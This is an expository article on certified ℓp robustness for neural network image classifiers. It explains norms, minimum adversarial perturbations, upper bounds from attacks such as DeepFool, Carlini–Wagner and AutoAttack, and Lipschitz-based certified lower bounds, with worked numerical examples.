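# Certified ℓp robustness bounds for neural network classifiers

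## Small input changes, norms, and the distance to a different answer

A certified ℓp robustness bound is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The distance is the ℓp norm of the difference between the two inputs, where ℓp norms are a family of ways to measure the size of a list of numbers. Interest in such proofs grew because neural networks that classify images accurately often change their answer when an image is altered in a way no person would notice. Testing can find such alterations, but a failed search does not prove that none exist.

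Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The input is a list of d numbers, the brightness values of an image on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class, often called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest score. The *margin* over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The answer cannot change while every margin stays positive, so we can study changes in the answer by studying the margins.

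In the standard case, the classifier is a ReLU network, a stack of layers that each compute weighted sums of their inputs and add a constant to each sum. Between layers, every unit applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise affine, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions and each score is a linear function plus a constant inside each region. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) builds its guarantees on this property. A large network has far too many regions to go through one by one.

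Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the defect widely known in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that deep image classifiers misclassify images almost indistinguishable from ones they get right, and named such images adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Biggio and colleagues with independently demonstrating the problem the same year, on neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier).

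Szegedy's group wanted to find the image closest to the original, in Euclidean distance, that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. According to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that problem can be very hard to solve. The group therefore minimized a weighted sum of the squared distance and a penalty for missing the target class, and searched over the weight. The field's early measurements were thus the sizes of changes that researchers had found, with no proof that smaller ones did not exist. Even so, the changes could be very small. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

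### What each norm permits

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of d changes to the input. For p ≥ 1 its ℓp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and three values of p account for nearly all the work. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. A limit on it permits a large change to a few pixels, and Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that the smallest ℓ1 changes are sparse, in the extreme case touching a single input value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance. It stays small when many pixels each change a little, and it also leaves room for a stronger change in one area. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so a limit on it lets every pixel move by up to the limit, all at once.

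The size of the same change can differ greatly between the three norms. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Changing one colour value from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on) has size 1 in all three norms. Shifting every value by 8/255, or eight steps in an 8-bit image, has size 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1.

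The *ℓp ball* around an input is the set of all inputs within a chosen ℓp distance of it, called the radius. For inputs with two values, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two inputs look to people, and they use these norms largely because earlier work did.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds, estimates and exact values

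The *minimum adversarial perturbation* is the smallest change, in a chosen norm, that gives the input a different class. If c(x) is the class predicted for x, its size is

$$\Delta_p(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_p : c(x+\delta) \neq c(x)\}.$$

The distance to a different answer varies from one input image to another. Papers report several kinds of number about this distance, and confusing them can easily make a network seem more robust than it is.

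Any perturbation that changes the answer gives an *upper bound* on the minimum, because the smallest such perturbation can be no larger. Attacks, the algorithms that search for these perturbations, produce only upper bounds. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define robustness at an input as the minimum above (in ℓ2), but their algorithm gives only an upper bound on it, which does not certify robustness. They say that the algorithm's greedy steps need not converge to the smallest perturbation.

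A *certified lower bound*, or *certified radius*, is a distance from an input within which the answer provably does not change. It holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The *certificate* is the proof, which covers one input and one radius. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.8 and a proof covers radius 0.3, the smallest change that alters the answer is between 0.3 and 0.8. The gap may reflect a weak attack, a loose proof or both. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks as approaching this minimum from above and proofs as approaching it from below.

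*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) formally defines both bounds and proposes CLEVER, a score that estimates the lower bound from sampled gradients. Unlike a true lower bound, this estimate can exceed the minimum adversarial distance, so a CLEVER score of 0.3 does not rule out an adversarial example at distance 0.2.

Computing the exact distance to a different answer requires finding a perturbation of that size that changes the answer and proving that no smaller one does, which is computationally hard for ReLU networks in general. A certificate for a radius ε only has to show that the lowest margin over each rival class in the ball is positive, without computing its value, because the answer is then constant on the ball.

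Papers use these terms differently. Brau and colleagues call the radius a "certificate", while Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, define "certified radius" as the exact distance and then bound it from below. More importantly, Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

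### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

To score a whole classifier, researchers fix a norm and a radius and compute *certified accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate at that radius. A classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its output, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at every radius because only a tenth of the test images are cats.

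Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that a particular attack fails to overturn. The true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and stable, lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. An experiment by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, shows how wide that interval can be. They trained a teacher network to resist attacks, then trained a student network of the same architecture to imitate it while also being easy to verify. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, as the attacker.

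| Network | Accuracy, no perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anything up to 42%. Its certified accuracy of zero is a rough estimate, which Melis and colleagues extrapolated after the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. That figure reflects only what the verifier could prove, and the teacher may well be more robust than the student. The student's robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point, but its ordinary accuracy is twenty points lower than the teacher's.

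Certified accuracy also means little without its radius, and the better of two networks at one radius may be worse at another. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results at several ℓ2 radii for networks whose design limits how fast the scores can change. One of them, SOC-20, gets 76.3% of the unperturbed images right, and its certified accuracy falls from 62.6% at radius 36/255 to 48.7% at 72/255 and 36.0% at 108/255. Another, AOL Large, gets only 71.6% of the unperturbed images right, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 49.0%.

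### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For one kind of classifier the exact distance takes a line of algebra. Suppose each score is linear, $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. Let c be the predicted class, j a rival, m the margin between them and $w = w_c - w_j$ the difference of their weights. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by $w\cdot\delta$. Hölder's inequality limits that change:

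$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The ℓq norm here is the *dual norm* of ℓp. It measures how much a linear function can change per unit of ℓp distance. The margin cannot reach zero unless $\|\delta\|_p$ is at least $m/\|w\|_q$, and some δ always achieves equality, so

$$\text{distance to the rival} = \frac{m}{\|w\|_q}.$$

With several rival classes, the distance to a different answer is the smallest of these distances. Hein and Andriushchenko give this result as the case where their general lower bound is exact, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the minimizing perturbation for every p in a lemma.

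The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The crossing makes sense once one thinks about how an attacker would spend the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker moves every input value the full amount in the harmful direction, so all the weights count and their absolute values add up. Under an ℓ1 limit it is best to spend everything on the most sensitive value, so only the largest weight matters. Take m = 2 and w = (3, −4):

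| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Exact distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) |

Suppose a, second rival has a margin of only 1.5 and a weight difference of (1.5, 2). It has the second-highest score, yet it is farther away than the first rival in all three norms, at 0.75 in ℓ1, 0.6 in ℓ2 and about 0.43 in ℓ∞. To get a distance from a margin, we have to divide it by a rate of change, and this is also true for deep networks. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. In the same plot, a network with a bounded rate of change has a certified radius of about 0.24.

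The formula also shows why small changes to each input value can change a classifier's answer when there are many values. For a linear classifier with 3,072 input values, a margin of 1 and weight differences of 0.01 in absolute value, the ℓ1 norm of the weight differences is 30.72, so a change of 1/30.72 per value, or about 8/255, can reduce the margin to zero. With four times as many values and weight differences of the same size, about 2/255 is enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the primary cause of adversarial examples in neural networks is the networks' linear nature, whereas earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting.

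These calculations ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. A lower bound remains valid without it, because the requirement only limits the attacker's options and so cannot reduce the true distance.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm implies a weaker one in any other. For every perturbation of d values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

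The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when all d values change by the same amount, as at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees only a radius of r/√d in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, √d = √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.009, or 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r guarantees the same radius in ℓ2, although r is then usually small by ℓ2 standards.

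A certified radius in ℓp carries over unchanged to ℓq if p > q, and otherwise is divided by $d^{1/p-1/q}$. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) uses this rule to compare methods. By the same rule, *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) calculates that an ℓ1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 implies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.072. This is about half of 36/255, the smallest benchmark radius in ℓ2 papers.

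Radii written as fractions of 255 are easy to confuse across norms. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives 1.739 as the ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is 443/255 in the same notation. The ℓ2 benchmark of 36/255 converts to only 0.65/255 in ℓ∞. This is less than one step of an 8-bit image, so the converted guarantee covers no stored image other than the original.

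Certificates in two norms can together imply a larger radius in a third norm than either implies alone. Suppose a classifier's answer is constant within an ℓ1 radius of 1 and also within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, with input dimension d = 3,072. Converting each guarantee separately gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.018 at best. Croce and Hein derive the exact ℓ2 radius that the two guarantees jointly imply, which is only slightly larger here, at 0.020. If the classifier is affine, however, its answer must also be constant on the convex hull of the two balls (all points on line segments between one ball and the other), and the ℓ2 radius rises to 0.1.

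### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes is enough to show how exact distances behave once the classifier has a bend in it. Let its margin be

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - 0.2,$$

and take the input x = (0.5, 0.7). The first unit receives 1.2 and passes it on. The second receives −0.2 and outputs zero. So g = 1.2 − 0 − 0.2 = 1. The two classes tie where g = 0, and the slightest step beyond changes the answer, so the exact distance is the distance from x to the nearest point with g = 0.

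Each unit is either on or off, which leaves four cases:

- First on, second off (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂). Here g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which is zero on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.2. Only the half with x₁ ≤ 0.1 belongs to this case.
- Both on (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂). Here g = 2x₂ − 0.2, which is zero where x₂ = 0.1. Only the half with x₁ ≥ 0.1 belongs to this case.
- First off, second on. Here g = −(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2, which is never above −0.2.
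- Both off. Here g = −0.2 everywhere.

The boundary therefore consists of two half-lines that meet at (0.1, 0.1), one slanted and one horizontal. The input is in the first case, with margin 1 and weights (1, 1). The linear formula gives a distance to the slanted line of 1/2 = 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 in ℓ2. In both norms the nearest point is (0, 0.2), which lies on the slanted half-line. Reaching the horizontal half-line requires lowering x₂ from 0.7 to 0.1. Since x₁ can stay at 0.5, the distance is 0.6 in every norm, and the point reached, (0.5, 0.1), is also on the boundary. The exact distance to the boundary is the smaller of the two distances, which is 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 0.6 in ℓ2.

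The norm thus determines which piece of the boundary is closest. In ℓ2, applying the linear formula only to the region that contains x gives 0.707, which is too large because the formula ignores the bend at x₁ = x₂, where the second unit switches on. This is still a valid upper bound, since (0, 0.2) is on the boundary. For a lower bound from the same region, Croce and Hein restate a theorem that if the nearest bend is closer than the region's own decision line, the answer cannot change within the distance to that bend. The bend is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141 away in ℓ2 and 0.1 away in ℓ∞, so this argument certifies less than a quarter of the true distance in either norm. Converting between norms also gives a weaker bound here, since the exact ℓ2 distance of 0.6 guarantees only 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 in ℓ∞, where the true distance is 0.5.

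## Upper bounds: the smallest perturbation an attack can find

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, and smaller perturbations give tighter upper bounds. DeepFool is the easiest to follow because each step applies the exact solution for a linear classifier to a network that is only approximately linear.

### DeepFool step by step

Start with two classes and a single score f whose sign gives the answer, like the margin g of the small example network. At the current point $x_i$, DeepFool replaces f with the linear function that has the same value and the same gradient there. It then moves to the nearest point where that linear function is zero. If v stands for the gradient at the current point, the move is

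$$x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i, \qquad r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|v\|_2^2}\,v.$$

The step has length $|f(x_i)|/\|v\|_2$, the margin divided by its rate of change. Because f is not linear, the new point usually misses the true boundary slightly, so the algorithm linearizes again and repeats until the sign of f changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so they lengthened the final perturbation by 2%. They also note that the two-class version is Newton's root-finding method applied to one equation with many unknowns.

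With more classes there is a boundary for each rival. Let c be the original class. For each rival k, DeepFool computes the score difference $f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i)$ and the gradient difference $w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)$. It picks the rival l with the nearest linearized boundary and steps onto that boundary:

$$l = \arg\min_{k\neq c} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_2}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\,w'_l.$$

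The choice of rival can change from one step to the next. For a general ℓp norm with p > 1, the dual norm takes the place of the Euclidean one:

$$l = \arg\min_{k\neq c} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_q}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_q^q}\,|w'_l|^{q-1}\odot \mathrm{sign}(w'_l),$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists value by value. In the ℓ∞ case q = 1, and every input value moves by the same amount, $|f'_l|/\|w'_l\|_1$, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

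On the example network, DeepFool starts at (0.5, 0.7), where the margin is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). The ℓ2 step is −½ · (1, 1), which leads to (0, 0.2). The margin there is zero, so the algorithm stops after one step with a perturbation of size 0.707 (0.721 with the 2% added). The true minimum is 0.6, reached by going straight down to (0.5, 0.1). DeepFool misses it because the second unit is off at the starting point and so doesn't affect the gradient there; it switches on only along the way down. In ℓ∞ the algorithm goes to the same point, and the perturbation size of 0.5 is the true minimum.

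Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conceded this weakness by calling the algorithm "greedy", but they believed its results were good approximations.

### The first measurements

The experiments in DeepFool are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a robustness figure depends on the attack used to measure it. DeepFool tested six networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For each network, it divided the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image and averaged the results. It compared its attack with the optimization of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount ε in a single step, in the direction that increases the training loss.

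| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
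| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

The times are per image, on a laptop for the first four networks and on a graphics card for the last two. DeepFool found perturbations only slightly smaller than those from the older optimization, but it was many times faster and usually needed fewer than three steps.

The comparison was unfavourable to the gradient sign method, which partly explains the large gap between it and DeepFool, about 25-fold for GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for each network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, so most images received a larger change than they needed. The gradient sign method is also designed for ℓ∞, while the table measures ℓ2. When they repeated the comparison in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, the gradient sign perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

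Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the four smaller networks for five more passes over the data, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's images raised measured robustness by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for Network in Network, and slightly lowered the test error of all four networks. Training on gradient sign images raised the test error of every network (from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network) and sometimes reduced robustness. The researchers suspected that the gradient sign perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and robustness fell.

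All these robustness figures come from DeepFool itself, though. A 50% rise in an upper bound does not establish that the minimum perturbation rose by 50%, or at all. In the same paper, the gradient sign method gave a misleading measure of robustness for a network trained on images generated by that method. It exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

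### Smaller perturbations from later attacks

Carlini and Wagner soon found much smaller perturbations by returning to the weighted-sum approach of Szegedy's group and choosing a better penalty. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The second term is the amount by which the target's score trails the highest other score, and it is zero once the target has the highest score. A binary search looks for the smallest weight c that still produces a misclassification, because a larger weight would favor misclassification over a small perturbation. In a comparison of seven penalties, the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, which earlier work had suggested most often.

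*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) compares DeepFool with a new attack aimed at the easiest wrong class. The new attack reduced the average ℓ2 distance from 2.11 to 1.36 on MNIST, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet. DeepFool therefore overstated the CIFAR-10 network's average distance to a different answer by a factor of at least five.

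*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) explains part of this gap. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbations often do neither. On a CIFAR-10 network, most of them still caused misclassification after being shortened by nearly 10%, far more than the 2% by which DeepFool deliberately overshoots. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1, averaged 0.89 for a small LeNet but only 0.14 for a ResNet-18. The paper's remedy is to run DeepFool until it finds a misclassified point, then project the perturbation onto the gradient direction at that point, and repeat both steps if the projected point falls short of the boundary.

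In the example network, the projection leaves the point (0, 0.2) at distance 0.707 because it already has both properties. These are necessary conditions for the closest point, but a point that is only locally the closest can satisfy them too. A different starting point helps. From (0.6, 0.5), where both units are on, DeepFool goes to (0.6, 0.1), which is 0.608 from the original input. Projecting then gives the true minimum, (0.5, 0.1), at distance 0.6. Carlini and Wagner used several random starting points to reduce the chance of getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

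The next table gives the median ℓ2 distances reported in *SuperDeepFool* for two networks, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. FAB and ALMA are other minimum-norm attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | MNIST, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 5.31 (43) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | failed on 95% of images (90,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 3.34 (10,000) |
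| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 1.37 (52) |

Every attack except DeepFool finds roughly the same distance on the ordinary network. On the robust network, the median distances differ by a factor of four, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest in 2016, hardly works. Agreement between attacks on ordinary networks is therefore weak evidence that they find nearly the smallest perturbation on a defended one, where the question usually matters.

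### Why defences that looked robust fell

An attack that fails can make a network look robust. Defensive distillation, an early and influential case, trains a second network to imitate the first network's probabilities, with the scores divided by a constant T during training but not when the network is in use. The defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) records that the defence was broken within a year.

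Carlini and Wagner traced the failures of earlier attacks to rounding. Distillation at T = 100 made the network's scores about a hundred times larger than usual, with the sum of their absolute values averaging 482, against 5.8 for an undistilled network. Scores this large push the computed probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and attacks that follow the gradient fail. Multiplying all scores by 100 does not move the decision boundary, because the margin and its rate of change grow by the same factor. An attack that uses the scores directly avoids the rounding problem. After distillation, the average distance for the easiest wrong class rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10, far too little to justify the original claims.

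Gradient masking occurs when the gradients stop being useful to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine uncertified defences at one leading conference relied on it. It can also arise unintentionally. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on gradient sign examples and measured 77% accuracy under the same one-step attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but 0% under AutoAttack.

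*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack in response to such failures, as a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. It checks whether a perturbation within a fixed radius changes the classifier's answer, so it measures accuracy under attack at that radius but does not give a distance for each image. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases a loss and moves back into the ball whenever it leaves. Both versions set their step sizes automatically, and one uses a loss that does not change when all scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

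Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The exception differed from its reported accuracy by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss alone left that model at 89.48%, while the version with the scale-free loss reduced it to zero by itself. On another model, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while the random search reduced it to 20.44%. Using different kinds of attack probably matters more than running any one of them for longer.

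The AutoAttack results also include a case where an upper bound can be checked against a proof. For an MNIST classifier trained for certification, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and a verifier proved at least 93.32%, so a stronger attack could lower the accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### How tight are the bounds in 2026?

Comparisons between attacks were unreliable for years. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that each new attack beat its predecessors under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model. It also identifies implementation faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. The benchmark gives every attack the same budget and scores it against the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image.

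In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Their algorithm divides a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the model) among the attacks, always adding the queries that bring the largest gain per query. One of the attacks is a new minimum-norm version of AutoAttack's gradient descent. They tested 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For ℓ0, which counts the changed input values, they also built an ensemble mainly around σ-zero, a 2025 attack.

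With 12,000 queries per image and AutoAttack's standard radii, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models in ℓ2, on 20 in ℓ1 and on 13 in ℓ∞. The largest differences were on ImageNet in ℓ2, where accuracy under attack fell from 20.3% to 15.5% for one model. In ℓ∞ the two methods typically differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. One would expect this pattern if ℓ∞ attacks, after years as the standard test, were close to the best that gradient methods can do and ℓ2 attacks could still be improved.

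None of this measures the distance to the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues say that their reference is only the best result from their own pool of gradient-based attacks, so it does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. The same limit affects a shortcut they recommend for comparing two defences. They reject a new model if it looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, since further queries can only make it look worse. This is a sensible screening rule, but some attack outside the pool might lower the established model's figures even further. To prove that one classifier is more robust than another at a given image, we need a certified radius for the first that exceeds the size of a successful perturbation for the second.

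### Limits that hold for every classifier

The upper bounds so far each concern one trained network. A different kind of upper bound comes from assumptions about the data and applies to every classifier, including ones nobody has built. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator G produces the images. Its input z is a list of k independent standard normal random numbers. G is smooth in the sense that moving z by a Euclidean distance t changes the image by at most Lt, in whichever norm we have chosen. The classifier may be any function at all, as long as it assigns no class to more than half of the images, which excludes a classifier that always answers "cat". Then, for every η > 0,

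$$P\big(\Delta(x)\le\eta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)},$$

where Δ(x) is the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation. For η = 2L the right-hand side is 0.83. No classifier could then have a certified radius of 2L or more on more than 17% of images, however good the proof method.

Suppose there are two classes and the boundary is z₁ = 0, so the first random number alone determines the class. The distance from z to the boundary is |z₁|, which is below 2 for 95% of draws. The length of z is about √k, or 100 when k = 10,000. If G roughly preserves relative distances, a change of 2% of an image's norm is therefore enough to change the class of nearly every image.

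No other boundary does better. The reason is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how much probability a set gains when we add all points within a fixed distance of it. Among sets of equal probability, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, half-spaces gain the least. Fawzi and colleagues apply this to each class i in turn, taking as the set all inputs z that lead to some other class. Adding the gains gives the sharper form of their theorem,

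$$P\big(\Delta(x)\le\eta\big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\Big[\Phi\big(a_i+\tfrac{\eta}{L}\big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big],$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(aᵢ) is the total probability of the classes other than i. The bound grows stricter with the number of equally common classes. They also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of their adversarial perturbations, which would help to explain why an attack built for one network often works on another.

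Other theorems use the same geometry with different assumptions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a version for data on a high-dimensional sphere, again regardless of the decision boundary's shape. Many such results assume that a classifier misclassifies some ordinary inputs and show that most inputs lie near one of them, but *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes others that apply even to a classifier with no test errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) instead makes assumptions about the network, and proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional ReLU networks with random weights and any constant depth.

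Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that real images may not satisfy the theorem's premises. Human vision is also a classifier, so the theorem applies to it. If people's answers are stable under small changes to an image, then no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural images.

Certificates make it possible to test this. The MNIST classifier with a proved accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 can have adversarial examples that close for at most 6.68% of its test images. If we treat that share as a probability and assume ten equally common classes, the sharper form of the theorem requires 0.3/L to be at most about 0.039, so L must be at least 7.7. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so a generator of these digits would have to be steep enough in places to turn a pixel from black to white when z moves by 0.13. A generator that steep is not usefully smooth, so the theorem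 places no real limit on ℓ∞ robustness for MNIST. The question remains open for CIFAR-10, because the student network of Melis and colleagues, with 35.84% certified accuracy at radius 8/255, requires only that L be at least about 0.06, which a smooth generator could easily satisfy.

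## Lower bounds from how fast the classifier can change

To certify a radius, we need a limit on how fast the margin can fall as the input moves. For a linear classifier, this limit is the dual norm of the weights. For other classifiers, it is the *Lipschitz constant* of the margin, the largest rate at which the margin changes with distance.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let c be the predicted class at x, j a rival and $g = f_c - f_j$ the margin. A number L is a valid Lipschitz bound for g if, for all inputs y and z,

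$$|g(y)-g(z)| \le L\,\|y-z\|_p.$$

Put y = x + δ and z = x. Then $g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L\|\delta\|_p$, and the right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is below g(x)/L. The rival cannot overtake c within that distance. Each rival j has its own margin $g_j$ and its own bound $L_j$, so the answer is constant within

$$\min_{j\neq c}\ \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

To find a valid L, follow the straight line from x to x + δ. If g is differentiable, its total change is the slope added up along the way:

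$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla g(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt.$$

Hölder's inequality bounds $\nabla g\cdot\delta$ by $\|\nabla g\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, so L can be the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ anywhere. A ReLU network has no gradient at its bends, but a straight line crosses between linear regions only finitely many times. Weng and colleagues therefore extended the guarantee to these networks by applying the argument to each stretch between bends and adding up the results.

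The radius is still valid if L is too large, though smaller than it could be. But if L is too small, the radius may exceed the true distance, so it is not a proven lower bound.

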